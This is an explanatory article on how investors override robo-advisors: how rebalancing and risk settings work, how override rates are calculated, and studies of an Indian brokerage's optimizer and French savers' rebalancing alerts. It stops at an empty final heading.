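# How Often Investors Override Robo-Advisors, and What It Shows About Control

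## How a robo-advisor manages money and where a client can step in

A robo-advisor is a service that recommends an investment portfolio by algorithm and, in most versions, also trades to maintain it. The first ones appeared after the 2008 financial crisis, when start-ups such as Betterment and Wealthfront began offering ordinary savers portfolio management that had mostly gone to the wealthy. Vanguard and Charles Schwab, two large, established investment firms, later launched their own. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, put the money managed by robo-advisors in the United States at more than $600 billion in 2019.

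A client hands some decisions to the robo-advisor and keeps others. Depending on the service, she may be able to reject a recommended trade, ask for more or less risk, pause automatic trading, or leave. Each of these is an override, an action that replaces or stops what the algorithm recommends or would do. Clients who rarely override may be content, may have stopped paying attention, or may lack retained control, which is the continuing ability to notice what the algorithm does, judge it and change it in time. A count of overrides alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Overrides are also hard to count correctly, because the same click means different things at different services.

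### From the questionnaire to the first purchase

Robo-advisors invest mostly in stocks and bonds. A stock is a share in the ownership of a company, and its price can swing a lot. Large-company stocks have lost money in about one year out of three, according to the *Beginners' Guide to Asset Allocation, Diversification, and Rebalancing* (2009) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A bond is a loan to a government or a company. Bonds usually earn less than stocks over the long run, but their prices also swing less. Most services buy stocks and bonds through exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which pool many investors' money into a basket of stocks or bonds and whose own shares trade on a stock exchange.

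A robo-advisor starts with an online questionnaire. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on robo-advisers, it typically covers the client's goals, time horizon, income, other assets and risk tolerance. An algorithm uses the answers to place the client on the provider's risk scale. That risk level determines the target allocation, which is the split between stocks, bonds and cash that the service aims to hold.

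This sorting is fairly crude. In their survey of the field, *Robo-Advising*, the finance economists D'Acunto and Rossi (2020) point out that everyone in the same category gets the same plan, and that the big US services typically disregard things like a child's upcoming college costs. The SEC adds that clients are often responsible for reporting any change in their circumstances. So some later overrides will correct a bad initial classification rather than reflect distrust of the algorithm.

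Most robo-advisors choose the target by some form of mean-variance analysis, which weighs a portfolio's expected return against the variance of that return. In the simplest version, with stocks and one safe asset, the formula is

stock share = (expected stock return − safe return) ÷ (γ × variance of stock returns)

where γ (gamma) stands for the client's aversion to risk. Suppose stocks should beat the safe asset by 4.8 percentage points a year and have a volatility of 20%, so that the variance is 0.04. A client with γ = 2 then gets 60% in stocks, and a client with γ = 3 gets 40%. Real services use more assets and add constraints, but the example shows what a client does when she moves the risk slider. She changes γ. The forecasts, the choice of funds and the trading rule all stay as they were.

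Once the client accepts the plan, the service buys the funds. If she brings an existing account, the service may first sell investments already in it. Under the agreement for Vanguard Digital Advisor, an automated service, enrolling an account counts as an order to sell whatever does not fit the recommended allocation.

### Drift and the rebalancing trade

Market movements then pull the portfolio away from its target. This gap is called drift. Betterment's *How and when will my portfolio be rebalanced?* defines it as the sum of each broad asset class's distance from its target, ignoring plus and minus signs, divided by two. Halving the sum avoids double counting, since any excess in one asset class is matched by a shortfall in others. Rebalancing means buying and selling to close the gap.

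Services differ on when to rebalance. Betterment's usual threshold is 3% drift. According to Vanguard's 2023 page *What do you get?*, Digital Advisor checks portfolios every trading day and rebalances when stock and bond holdings have shifted more than 5% from the chosen mix. Other services rebalance on a schedule, usually once a quarter, according to D'Acunto and Rossi. Betterment's *Rebalancing and Auto-Adjust Disclosure* describes two ways of rebalancing. The first uses cash flows, such as putting a new deposit into holdings that are below target. The second sells one holding to buy another, and is used only when cash flows are not enough and the account is above a minimum balance.

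A client with $10,000 and a target of 60% stocks holds $6,000 in a stock fund and $4,000 in a bond fund. If stocks fall 30% and bonds stay flat, the stock fund is worth $4,200 and the whole portfolio $8,200, so stocks make up 51.2% of it. The drift is 8.8 percentage points, well past either company's threshold. To bring stocks back to 60%, or $4,920, the algorithm sells $720 of bonds and puts the money into the stock fund, which has just lost $1,800.

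If she has paused rebalancing, the algorithm makes no trades. She keeps $4,200 in stocks and $4,000 in bonds, a more cautious mix than the one she signed up for. If she instead cuts her stock target to 40%, the target holding becomes $3,280, and the algorithm follows the new instruction by selling $920 of stocks. Under her original target it would have bought $720 of stocks, so the difference is $1,640, a fifth of the portfolio.

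| Client's choice after the fall | Stock trade | Stocks / bonds afterwards | Value if stocks regain their old price | Value if stocks fall another 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the algorithm alone | Buys $720 | $4,920 / $3,280 | $10,309 | $7,216 |
| Pauses rebalancing | None | $4,200 / $4,000 | $10,000 | $7,360 |
| Cuts the target to 40% | Sells $920 | $3,280 / $4,920 | $9,606 | $7,544 |

The last two columns assume that bonds stay flat and that there are no further trades, taxes or costs. They show that an override can turn out well or badly depending on what the market does next. Capponi and colleagues give a theoretical argument against cutting stocks in a downturn. Their model assumes that stocks offer a better reward for each unit of risk during economic contractions, so a client who cuts then gives up return when risk is best rewarded. They cite a long line of finance research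 for that assumption, but the argument holds on average over many downturns, so it is a weaker guide for a client in the middle of one.

Pausing also has no effect much of the time. In this two-fund portfolio, stocks would have to fall by about 12% for drift to reach three points, and by about 18.5% for it to reach five. Until then, a client who has paused holds the same portfolio as one who has not, apart from the effect of any deposits or withdrawals.

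### Who has to say yes

D'Acunto and Rossi classify robo-advisors by four features: how closely the advice fits the individual, how involved the client is in each decision, how much discretion the client has to deviate from the advice, and whether a human adviser takes part. Involvement and discretion matter most for overrides.

D'Acunto and Rossi place services on a scale of client involvement. At one end are services that ask the client to approve every trade, mostly used by people who trade individual stocks. The algorithm prepares the orders, but the client keeps the authority and clicks to carry them out. D'Acunto and Rossi would reserve the term "robo-advising" for this type. At the other end are services for long-term saving, where the client approves a plan once and the algorithm then trades without asking. They suggest "robo-managers" as a more accurate name for these services, but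 it has not caught on. This second arrangement is default implementation, meaning the algorithm's choice goes through unless the client acts to change it.

This difference matters when counting overrides. If trades need approval, a client who ignores her messages blocks every trade and looks sceptical, whereas if trades go ahead by default, the same client lets every trade through and looks satisfied.

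According to an article from Brookings, the Washington research institute, services are more successful when they agree on a plan with the client and then automate it, because clients who must keep making an effort lose interest and the early benefits fade. The article also says that full automation without regular involvement raises questions about freedom of choice and consent. Both points seem right. Automation works because clients can stop paying attention, but this also makes it harder to tell whether clients who do nothing agree with the service's decisions or haven't noticed them.

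D'Acunto and Rossi call the investor's ability to override the recommendation "discretion." At services that allow a lot of discretion, the client can change the proposed weights, carry out some trades and skip others, or add a stock of her own and have the algorithm optimize around it. Other services let the client take more or less risk than the algorithm suggests, within limits, but she cannot accept one part of the plan and refuse another. Under Vanguard's Digital Advisor agreement, for example, enrolled clients cannot place orders for specific holdings in their managed accounts, so a client who dislikes one fund must either keep it or leave the service.

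Personalization affects overrides less directly, because a poor fit gives clients more reason to intervene but no extra way to do so. The simplest case of personalization is the target-date fund, which D'Acunto and Rossi count as a primitive robo-advisor. This type of retirement fund moves from stocks to bonds on a fixed schedule based only on the year the investor expects to retire.

Hybrid robo-advisors automate the portfolio, as purely automated services do, but also give clients a human adviser. D'Acunto and Rossi think these advisers are crucial for keeping frightened clients invested when markets fall. At Vanguard's hybrid service, Personal Advisor Services, the adviser can also change some of the algorithm's allocations by hand after hearing what the client wants. An override that a client requests by phone there can therefore appear in the data as the adviser's action.

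In *A Classification of Decision Automation and Delegation in Digital Investment Management Systems*, Rühr, Streich and colleagues examined 30 services from the United States, Europe and Australia, all founded between 2006 and 2017. They ran a sample investor through each one and questioned support staff where the website was unclear. In 67% of the services, the client could influence the risk profile, usually by adjusting the one the system proposed. Rebalancing happened without the client's involvement in 63% and was not offered in another 10%, which leaves about 27% where the client had some part in it. None of the 30 let the client choose which funds were eligible. In the most common pattern, found in 53% of the services, the client influenced the risk profile at the start and the system handled everything after that. The sample is small and several years old, so the exact percentages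 deserve little weight today, but the most common pattern also fits the current rules at Betterment and Vanguard.

### What each action reveals

If a client reads a recommended trade and rejects it, she clearly disagrees with it. At a service that trades only with her approval, a researcher has to know whether she opened the message before counting a missing click as a refusal.

A change of risk level is harder to interpret. The SEC's guide lists ordinary reasons for changing an allocation, such as a goal getting closer or a change in the client's finances, risk tolerance or goal. None of these implies dissatisfaction with the algorithm. Capponi and colleagues, however, model clients who exaggerate their aversion to risk after a bad market, and they treat this bias as a form of overriding. Timing helps to distinguish the two, because birthdays and new jobs don't cluster in the weeks after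 a crash, although job losses can. The provider's rules also affect the number of changes. Capponi and colleagues quote a Wealthfront policy of the time that allowed one change of risk score a month and encouraged anyone who attempted more than three in a year to find another manager.

A client who changes her allocation can also switch off later adjustments without asking to. Betterment's auto-adjust feature gradually lowers the share of stocks as the client's goal approaches. It turns on automatically if she accepts the recommended allocation, but turns off if she picks any other, and her allocation then stays where she set it. Someone who raised her stock share by a few points at 35 may have turned off the reduction that was due at 60, and a record of her actions would contain only a single click.

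Pausing rebalancing most directly suggests that a client disapproves of the algorithm's trading, because she keeps the portfolio and the target and stops only the trades. But she may be pausing to avoid taxes, since selling a fund at a profit can bring a tax bill. Rules on pausing vary considerably among providers. At Betterment, a client must email support, and the pause stops only rebalancing that sells one holding to buy another.

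Researchers cannot reliably identify paused accounts by looking for portfolios that are off target. Betterment explains that its algorithm may leave an account off target when the only holdings it could sell would incur the higher US tax on short-term gains. The company may also postpone rebalancing on days of extreme trading volume, which are the days of most interest to anyone studying a crash.

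A client who quits is judging the whole product, including the fee, the app and the customer service. She has turned away from algorithms if she goes back to picking her own stocks, but not if she moves to a cheaper robo-advisor.

Withdrawals need to be counted separately, because a client may take out $2,000 to fix a roof without having any opinion about the algorithm. In March 2020, many households lost income in the same weeks that stock prices collapsed, so a rise in withdrawals then could reflect fear, need or both.

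Clients can act on their disagreement with a robo-advisor without changing their managed accounts. Betterment, for example, also offers accounts in which clients make their own trades. A nervous client can reduce her risk by selling stocks there and leaving her managed portfolio alone, in which case the robo-advisor's records show no action by her.

### Counting overrides

The override rate is the share of clients able to override who do so in a stated period:

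override rate = clients who overrode at least once in the period ÷ clients who could have overridden in the period

Most problems with calculating an override rate come from the denominator. A pausing rate should exclude clients whose provider offers no pause button and clients whose balances are too small for the service to rebalance by selling. Including them makes clients look more passive than they are. The quit rate is calculated the same way, by dividing the number of clients who leave by the number enrolled.

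Studies report rates over different periods, so comparing them often means turning a monthly rate into an annual one. Let h be the chance that a client acts in a given month. The chance that she does not act is 1 − h, the chance that she gets through twelve months without acting is (1 − h)^12, and so

annual rate = 1 − (1 − h)^12

A monthly rate of h = 0.5% gives an annual rate of 5.8%. Multiplying by twelve gives 6%, which is close enough, but the error grows at higher rates. For a monthly rate of 5%, the formula gives 46% a year, while multiplying by twelve gives 60%. Mortgage analysts use the same formula for borrowers who repay early, according to Cbonds, a bond-data company.

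The formula assumes that h is the same every month and for every client who has not yet acted. This is a tolerable approximation for quitting, since a client can only leave once, but it may fail for changes of risk level. If 0.5% of clients change their settings each month, the annual override rate is 0.5% when they are the same clients every month and 6% when they are different clients each time.

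The assumption of a constant h also fails in a crash. Suppose the monthly rate is 0.5% for eleven months and 3% in the crash month. The true annual rate is 8.2%, but annualizing the crash month alone would give 31%.

For comparing a crash with normal times, the more useful figure is the crash ratio:

crash ratio = rate of an action during a market fall ÷ rate of the same action in a stated normal period

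Both rates must cover periods of equal length. In the example just given, the ratio is 3% ÷ 0.5%, or 6. That can exaggerate the reaction, because 97% of clients still did nothing in the month of the crash. The ratio also depends on which months count as normal, since a calm stretch with almost no overrides makes any later reaction look large. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the two rates behind it.

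Researchers also count overrides in different ways, which can produce very different rates. If a service sends each of its 1,000 clients one recommendation a month, it sends 12,000 a year. If fifty clients reject six each and nobody else rejects any, the override rate is 5% by client but 2.5% by decision (300 out of 12,000). If those fifty clients have $100,000 each and everyone else has $10,000, they hold $5 million of the service's $14.5 million, so the rate by share of money invested is 34%.

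The count by client measures how many people ever step in. The count by decision measures how often clients let the algorithm's decisions stand, and it can mislead in a crash. Falling prices push more portfolios past the drift threshold, so the service sends out more recommendations, and the number of rejections rises even if clients are no more likely to refuse each one. The count by money matters most to the provider, and a few large accounts can dominate it.

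## An Indian brokerage where clients approve the recommended trades

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D’Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) examines a tool that could not trade without the client's approval, offered by a large brokerage in India. Rejections of such a tool's advice should be easy to count, because the client either clicks to approve each recommendation or doesn't. The paper focuses on what happened to the portfolios and habits of clients who used the tool, and pays much less attention to clients who looked at the advice and turned it down. It is still useful for understanding overrides, because clients could refuse the advice just by closing the page.

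The brokerage had more than 800,000 retail accounts, according to slides by D'Acunto and colleagues. Its clients mostly held individual stocks and already had access to human advisers. On July 14, 2015, the company added a free online tool called Portfolio Optimizer.

### From current holdings to a single click

According to the working-paper version of *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018), the tool loads the stocks in a client's account when she opens it, although she can enter different ones. She can also let it consider up to 15 extra stocks, which the brokerage picks each day from the most heavily traded in India. The brokerage follows no strict rule in picking them, so its choices shape the advice before the algorithm starts.

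The algorithm then applies mean-variance optimization. With one stock fund and one safe asset, this only means deciding how much risk to take. With many stocks, the algorithm also has to account for how their prices move together. For two stocks, the variance of the portfolio's return is

variance = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of money in each stock, σ₁ and σ₂ are their volatilities, and ρ (rho) is their correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. With more stocks, the formula has one term like the last for every pair. Suppose a client has everything in one stock with a volatility of 40%, and a second stock has the same volatility, the same expected return and a correlation of 0.3 with the first. If she splits her money equally, volatility falls to about 32% and her expected return stays the same.

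By default, the optimizer searches for the weights with the highest Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return above the safe rate divided by volatility. If both stocks in the example are expected to return 8 percentage points more than the safe rate, the split raises the ratio from 0.20 to 0.25.

The optimization is "constrained" because no weight can be negative. If two stocks have equal volatility and a correlation of 0.5, and one is expected to beat the safe rate by 10 points and the other by 2, the best weights without the constraint are 150% and −50%. The client would have to sell borrowed shares of the weaker stock (short selling) and put the proceeds into the stronger one. The Indian tool instead gives the weaker stock a weight of zero and recommends selling any shares of it the client owns, so a tool for diversification can recommend holding fewer stocks.

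These calculations need many estimates. The median user held 11 stocks at the start of 2016, and adding all 15 extra stocks would make 26, or 325 pairs. The tool estimates risk from three years of daily prices and uses shrinkage, which pulls extreme estimates toward more moderate ones. D'Acunto and colleagues warn that three years may still be too short for stable results, and that the tool probably puts too much money into stocks that have already risen a lot. So a client who rejected its advice wasn't necessarily wrong.

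The client sees her current portfolio and the proposed one marked on a chart of the efficient frontier, the set of portfolios with the highest expected return for each level of risk. She can ask for a particular level of risk or return instead, but clients did this in less than 5% of cases. She can also try out alternatives and carry out whichever one she chooses, as D'Acunto and colleagues explained in a 2018 conference talk. The tool draws up all the buy and sell orders needed to reach the chosen portfolio without new money, but it changes nothing in her account unless she clicks once to send them as a batch.

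### Separating the tool from the people who used it

In the working paper, D'Acunto and colleagues combine records of every use of the optimizer from July 2015 to February 2017 with clients' trades and logins from April 2015 to January 2017 and monthly holdings for 2016. About 12,700 accounts used the optimizer at least once. Among accounts that traded at all, 11,265 used it and about 254,000 did not, a take-up rate of 4.2%.

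Users and non-users were similar in age, sex and length of time with the brokerage, but users were much more active. They averaged 186 trades over the period, compared with 122 for non-users, and held 16 stocks at the start of 2016, compared with 9. They also had about two and a half times as much money in their accounts. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore attribute to the tool differences that were there before it existed.

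D'Acunto and colleagues first deal with this by comparing each user with herself, usually in the month before and the month after her first use. This removes the effect of anything about her that stays the same, such as her education. The comparison doesn't help if she opened the optimizer because she had just decided to overhaul her portfolio, since she might have made similar trades without it.

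Their second method uses missed phone calls. The brokerage asked advisers to call clients and promote the tool, and its records show which calls went through. The treated group consists of clients who answered and used the optimizer during the call. The control group consists of clients whom advisers tried to reach on the same day but who didn't pick up, and who didn't use the tool in the next thirty days. The estimated effect is

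effect = (after − before, reached clients) − (after − before, missed clients)

The design is clever because advisers chose both groups in the same way. But Li An (2018), in *Discussion on “The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising”*, objects that clients don't miss calls at random. Some see the broker's number and don't answer because they don't want advice. A bigger problem for studying overrides is that neither group includes clients who answered, heard the pitch and declined to use the tool. The treated group therefore contains only people who were willing to try the tool, and the study leaves out the clearest refusals in the data. Comparing everyone who answered with everyone who didn't would be cleaner.

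### What changed after clients used the tool

The working paper's average results from both methods are below. "Not clear" means that the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

| Outcome | Before and after first use | Compared with missed-call clients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stocks held | +0.16 | +0.34 (not clear) |
| Monthly volatility above the market's | −0.6 points | +0.2 points (not clear) |
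| Portfolio return minus market return | +0.5 points | +3.1 points |
| Trading fees | +155 rupees | +319 rupees (borderline) |
| Days with a login | +0.85 | +1.0 |
| Disposition effect | −0.6 points | −0.8 points |
| Trend chasing (rising days out of five) | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Rank effect, best-performing stocks | −5.7 points | −5.8 points |

Changes in diversification differed greatly between clients, which the averages don't show. Clients who started with one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held, and their volatility fell the most. Clients with more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer, as one would expect if the optimizer gave some of their holdings a weight of zero. Butt (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising (Digest summary)*, reports the same pattern in the published article, with volatility falling less for clients who already held more than ten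 stocks.

The evidence that volatility fell is weaker than it first looks, because the fall disappears in the missed-call comparison. The extra return of 3.1 percentage points is six times the before-and-after estimate and is based on only 542 clients. Returns may have improved for people who started with very few stocks, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

Trading fees rose by about 15% on average in the before-and-after comparison. The increase was concentrated among clients who were already well diversified, and their returns didn't improve. In their slides, D'Acunto and colleagues conclude that these clients "use the optimizer too often." Li An points out that a brokerage earns fees when clients trade, while textbook diversification requires very little trading. A well-diversified client who ignored the tool may have saved money. Logins rose in every group, from about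 10 days a month to 11, so using the algorithm didn't make clients stop watching their accounts, at least at first.

The remaining rows measure three common trading habits. One is the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning stocks and keep losing ones. Researchers measure it as the share of gains investors cash in minus the share of losses they cash in. Someone with ten winning and ten losing stocks who sells three winners and one loser has a disposition effect of 30% − 10%, or 20 points. The average among users was only about 2 points, and it fell by 0.6 points, or roughly 30%.

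Trend chasing means buying stocks that have just gone up. Clients as a group weren't doing this to begin with, since the stocks they bought had risen on an average of 2.45 of the five trading days before purchase, less than half. That average then fell by only 0.03 days. The rank effect is the tendency to sell one's best and worst performers and ignore those in between. The excess selling of the best stocks fell by 5.7 percentage points, a large change given that clients had been selling 22% of them. The excess selling of the worst stocks was small before and didn't clearly change.

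D'Acunto and colleagues also report that the disposition effect shrank for about 60% of clients who started with a mild case and almost 85% of those who started with a severe one. Some of that gap is probably regression to the mean. People who look extremely biased in one period do so partly by chance, so they tend to look less biased in the next whether or not they use a tool.

It is also unclear whether clients learned anything. The optimizer's trades don't depend on which of a client's stocks are at a loss, so her measured bias can fall simply because the algorithm's trades are mixed with her own. D'Acunto and colleagues raise both this possibility and learning, but don't separate them. Li An finds it hard to see why a single recommendation about diversification would change so many habits, and suggests clients may have been excited about a new toy. In their talk, D'Acunto and colleagues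 say it is unclear whether the effects are permanent.

### How often clients turned the advice down

The working paper gives no acceptance or rejection rate, though one could have been calculated from the data. The brokerage recorded the proposed weight of every stock each time a client used the optimizer, as well as the time of every trade. Matching these records would show how many proposals clients carried out, how many they changed first and how many they dropped.

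The only reliable figure D'Acunto and colleagues give on repeat use is that the median user used the optimizer once, so at least half of users never came back. Some may have disliked the advice, while others may have taken it and seen no need for more, since the tool doesn't monitor drift or send reminders. The working paper also mentions an average of 2,000 requests a week, 1,200 of them from first-time users, which would mean returning clients made 40% of requests. That share is unreliable because 1,200 new users a week for 19 months adds up to about 100,000 people, nearly eight times the number of accounts that ever used the tool.

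The closest thing to evidence of rejection is the share of clients whose number of stocks stayed the same. Among those who started with one or two stocks, about 38% held more in the month after using the tool and about 5% held fewer, so roughly 57% held the same number. Among those who started with more than ten, 22% held more and 24% held fewer, so 54% held the same number. An unchanged number is stronger evidence of rejection in the first group, where diversifying almost always means buying something new. But a client can follow a recommendation by shifting money among the stocks she already owns, and some of the clients whose number did change were making trades of their own. The figures suggest that many people looked at a proposal and did little with it, but they aren't precise enough to show how many.

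Even with complete data, the rejection rate would depend on whether decisions or clients are counted. The tool encourages clients to experiment, so someone might run it five times with different stocks and carry out only the last version. She would have rejected 80% of the recommendations but would still count as a client who accepted the advice.

### Approving trades and stopping them

Ignoring a recommendation blocks the trade at the Indian brokerage but lets it through at an automated service, so clients with the same opinions can appear to reject far more recommendations at the brokerage. In a hypothetical group of 100 clients who each receive one recommendation, 30 read it and agree, 10 read it and disagree, and 60 never look. If trades need approval, 30 go through and the rejection rate is 70%. If trades go ahead unless a client stops them, 90 go through and the override rate is 10%.

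Even if D'Acunto and colleagues had published a rejection rate for the Indian tool, it therefore couldn't be compared with the quit rate of an automated service. The rejection rate would also count proposals, while the quit rate counts clients. A closer comparison is with French savers who receive rebalancing alerts and can ignore them, though they get the alerts without asking, while the Indian clients had to open the optimizer themselves. The 96% of trading clients who never opened it shouldn't be counted as rejecting its recommendations, because they never saw any.

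Clients may also fail to act on recommendations because accepting them takes too much work. In an early draft, D'Acunto and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which very few investors followed unbiased advice, and suggest that the advice may have been too complicated to carry out. They see the Indian tool's batch order as the crucial difference. If they are right, a brokerage could lower its rejection rate by removing a few steps from the order form, without changing its recommendations or clients' opinions of them.

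Clients must approve every batch of trades, which gives them a veto, and D'Acunto and colleagues argue that this control makes people more willing to use an algorithm. The veto doesn't guarantee that clients judge the advice carefully. One click can approve a dozen trades, clients kept the tool's default objective more than 95% of the time, and those in the treated group were on the phone with an adviser who was promoting the product. Measuring the effect of the approval step itself requires giving similar people the same advice, asking some to approve it and carrying it out by default for the rest. A later experiment made this comparison.

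## French employee savings plans where clients may ignore rebalancing alerts

In August 2017, the French asset manager Amundi introduced a robo-advisor that emails clients when their portfolios drift too far from their targets. Like the Indian tool, it leaves the final decision to the client, but the Indian tool gave advice only when a client opened it. The email alerts let researchers count how often clients were prompted and how often they acted. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) does this with monthly records from January 2016 to June 2021, a period that includes the crash of early 2020. Brière works for Amundi, which supplied the data.

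The robo-advisor operates inside employee savings plans. Each year, employees receive part of their pay to divide among funds their employer offers. They usually can't withdraw the money for five years, or in some plans until retirement, but they can move it between funds at any time without a transaction fee.

According to Amundi's summary, the study compared about 20,000 users with 60,000 savers who had no robo-advisor. The figure for users is too high, since 14,635 people had subscribed by November 2018, with 18,164 accounts. The 60,000 are three random samples of 20,000: employees whose company didn't offer the service, employees who had the offer and showed no interest, and the "robo-curious," who started signing up but never subscribed. Bianchi and Brière dropped anyone who made no transaction during the period, so the most passive savers are missing.

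### From the first proposal to the alert

Once an employer agrees to offer the service, employees hear about it by email. Those interested fill in a questionnaire, and the robot proposes an allocation among the funds already in the plan, shown next to the current one. If the saver accepts, the robot makes the trades. If she declines, the service ends, according to *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice* (Brière and Bianchi, 2022), an earlier version of the study. Accepting doesn't commit her to anything, and she can change her allocation again right away.

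From then on, the robot compares her holdings with the target. It sends an alert if, for at least one type of fund,

|current share − target share| > threshold

and it applies a similar test to a standard European indicator of portfolio risk. Amundi keeps the thresholds confidential. Savers who received an alert were on average 6.2 percentage points away from their target share of stocks, but that isn't the threshold, because a gap in another type of fund can also trigger an alert.

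The email tells the saver that her portfolio no longer matches the target and suggests that she log in. She sees the recommended trades only after logging in, and the robot carries them out only if she accepts. According to the 2022 version, a saver whose portfolio stays off target gets a second email the following month. After that the emails stop, even if the gap remains.

### Accepting or declining the service

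By November 2018, 646,884 employees at about 8,000 companies had access to the service. Of these employees, 189,918 (29%) signed an agreement to begin the process, and 14,635 subscribed, or 7.7% of those who signed and 2.3% of those with access.

The 92% of savers who declined were deciding whether to pay for a service as well as whether to accept the algorithm's advice, so some may not have rejected the advice itself. Users paid an average fee of 0.05% of their portfolio, compared with 0.01% for other savers, according to Brière and Bianchi. A saver could also decline and copy the proposed allocation by hand. Most don't seem to have declined because they already held roughly what the robot proposed, since only 7% of the robo-curious had a share of stocks within five points of its proposal. People were more likely to subscribe when the robot proposed a bigger change. A 27-point increase in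 the gap between the proposed and current share of stocks was associated with a 4.3-point rise in the chance of subscribing, which averaged 7%.

*Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026), a follow-up on the same savers, reports much higher acceptance rates of 42% for men and 37% for women. Its sample includes all of the subscribers but only 20,000 of the roughly 175,000 people who declined, so the rates are useful for comparing groups but don't show how often savers accepted overall. The difference between men and women was about 2 points when the robot didn't propose more stocks and 4.5 points when it did. The paper describes women as "twice less likely" to subscribe when the robot proposed more stocks, but its regression shows that the gap was about twice as wide, which is a much smaller effect.

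Bianchi and Brière (2021), in *Robo-Advising for Small Investors*, found no subscriber who had cancelled the service by November 2018, about fifteen months after its launch. But clients who disliked the robot's trades could stop them by ignoring an email, so they had little reason to cancel apart from the small fee.

### How often savers acted on an alert

Users had an alert in 8.6% of the months after they subscribed, or about one month a year. They rebalanced in 44% of the months with an alert.

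The records are monthly, so they can't show whether savers acted within hours or weeks. A saver who gets an email on May 29 and rebalances on June 2 has acted within five days. But if her portfolio is still past the threshold in June, the data show one alert month without a trade and one with, a response rate of 50%. The share of savers who eventually respond is therefore probably higher than 44%. If the chance of acting were 44% in each of two months, 69% would act within two months. The real figure is likely lower, because people who ignore the first email are probably less responsive than average.

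Some users who acted on an alert would have traded without it, because alerts often follow large market moves, which prompt people to look at their savings anyway. Bianchi and Brière know the algorithm, so they could work out when each of the robo-curious would have received an alert as a subscriber. The robo-curious were about 10 percentage points more likely to rebalance in those months than in others. The increase for users was 29.5 points larger than that. Amundi also emailed users to ask them to complete a questionnaire required by regulators. Those emails didn't bring portfolios closer to target, so a general reminder that the account exists doesn't seem to be enough.

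In about 85% of the months when users rebalanced, their trades included the one the robot recommended. If that share also held in alert months, users made the recommended trade after about 37% of alerts. This estimate is rough because only about half of the months with rebalancing were alert months.

Age, sex and wealth made little difference. Women were about 1.5 points less likely than men to rebalance after an alert, but when they did rebalance, they were about 2 points more likely to follow the recommendation.

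### Distance from target and the robo-curious comparison

Bianchi and Brière estimate the effect of alerts on portfolios with the same kind of comparison as the Indian study's missed-call test. They measure how much each group's distance from target, the gap between the actual and target share of stocks, changes from the month before an alert to the month after it. They then subtract the robo-curious' change from the users'. For the robo-curious, the alert is the one they would have received, and the target is the allocation they held when they completed the questionnaire. Because both groups face the same markets, the subtraction removes market movements that affect them equally.

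The alerts mostly prevented gaps from growing. The estimated effect is a reduction of 4.6 points, compared with an average gap of 6.2 points. A month after an alert, the average user was only 0.6 points closer to her target than a month before it, while the average robo-curious investor was 4.0 points further away.

Earlier versions of the study reported larger numbers. Using data to November 2018, Bianchi and Brière found an average gap of 11.6 points at an alert and an estimated reduction of 7.2 points. The final version covers a longer period and defines alerts differently. The 2022 version includes a cleaner comparison between users whose drift was just above the alert threshold and users just below it, who should be nearly identical except that only the first group received the email. The alert reduced the gap in stocks by 1.27 points. That estimate applies only to people near the threshold,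 who had less to correct than those far past it.

The robo-curious are a better comparison group than savers who never looked at the service, because they were interested enough to start signing up, but they still chose not to subscribe. People who pay for a service that sends alerts are presumably more willing than others to act on them, so the results may not apply to savers enrolled without asking for the service. Bianchi and Brière leave open whether the findings extend to other groups.

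As with the Indian tool, a new interest in investing could lead someone both to subscribe and to trade more. This is a bigger problem for estimates of what happened after sign-up than for estimates around alerts, because the timing of alerts depends largely on the market. The behavior of users and the robo-curious also did not differ significantly in the six months before an alert.

Another difficulty is that only users agreed to a target. They accepted an allocation that the robot would help them maintain, while the target for the robo-curious is just the allocation they held on the day they finished the questionnaire. If a robo-curious saver later decides to hold fewer stocks, the calculation counts this as moving away from her target.

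### What automatic rebalancing would have earned

Bianchi and Brière also compare users' actual returns in the month after each alert with an estimate of what they would have earned if the robot had immediately rebalanced their portfolios as it recommended. Automatic rebalancing would have added 0.054 percentage points a year according to the body of the paper, or 0.025 according to its introduction. From September 2017 to June 2021, users earned 12.61% in total, and automation would have raised that to 12.85%, a difference of €24 on €10,000.

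The authors conclude that letting savers keep control costs little on average. This is partly because the robot rarely sends alerts and the gaps are small. Suppose a user has one alert a year, a 56% chance of ignoring it and a gap of 6.2 points. Even if stocks beat her other funds by a percentage point in the next month, ignoring alerts would cost her about 0.035 points a year. The low cost is therefore weak evidence of whether savers made good decisions.

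Results also varied widely around the average. Automation would have added 4.1 percentage points a year to the return of a user at the top 1% of the range, while a user at the bottom 1% earned 8.7 points more by making her own decisions. These returns cover less than four years and aren't adjusted for risk, so some users may have been lucky. The calculation also assumes that the same people would have subscribed to an automatic service, which can't be tested with these data.

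Comparing users with the robo-curious gives a very different impression of how much rebalancing matters. Bianchi and Brière look at 1,295 robo-curious savers whose share of stocks was already within five points of the robot's proposal. Subscribing would have changed that share little at first, so any later difference in returns should come mainly from how the two groups rebalanced. These savers earned 7.03% over the period, 5.6 points less than users.

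Acting on fewer than half of alerts was associated with a gain of 5.6 points, yet acting on all the rest would add only 0.24. One possible explanation for this odd result is that the robo-curious did worse than if they had simply failed to rebalance. Their trades tended to go in the opposite direction from users' trades, which could mean they bought stocks after a rise and sold after a fall. Another is that people who declined the service differed from subscribers in ways that affected their returns, in which case the study overstates the benefit of rebalancing. The estimates do depend on the comparison group. Subscribing was associated with 2.6 points of extra return a year compared with all the robo-curious, but 4.2 points compared with employees whose company didn't offer the service.

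### Responses when markets fell

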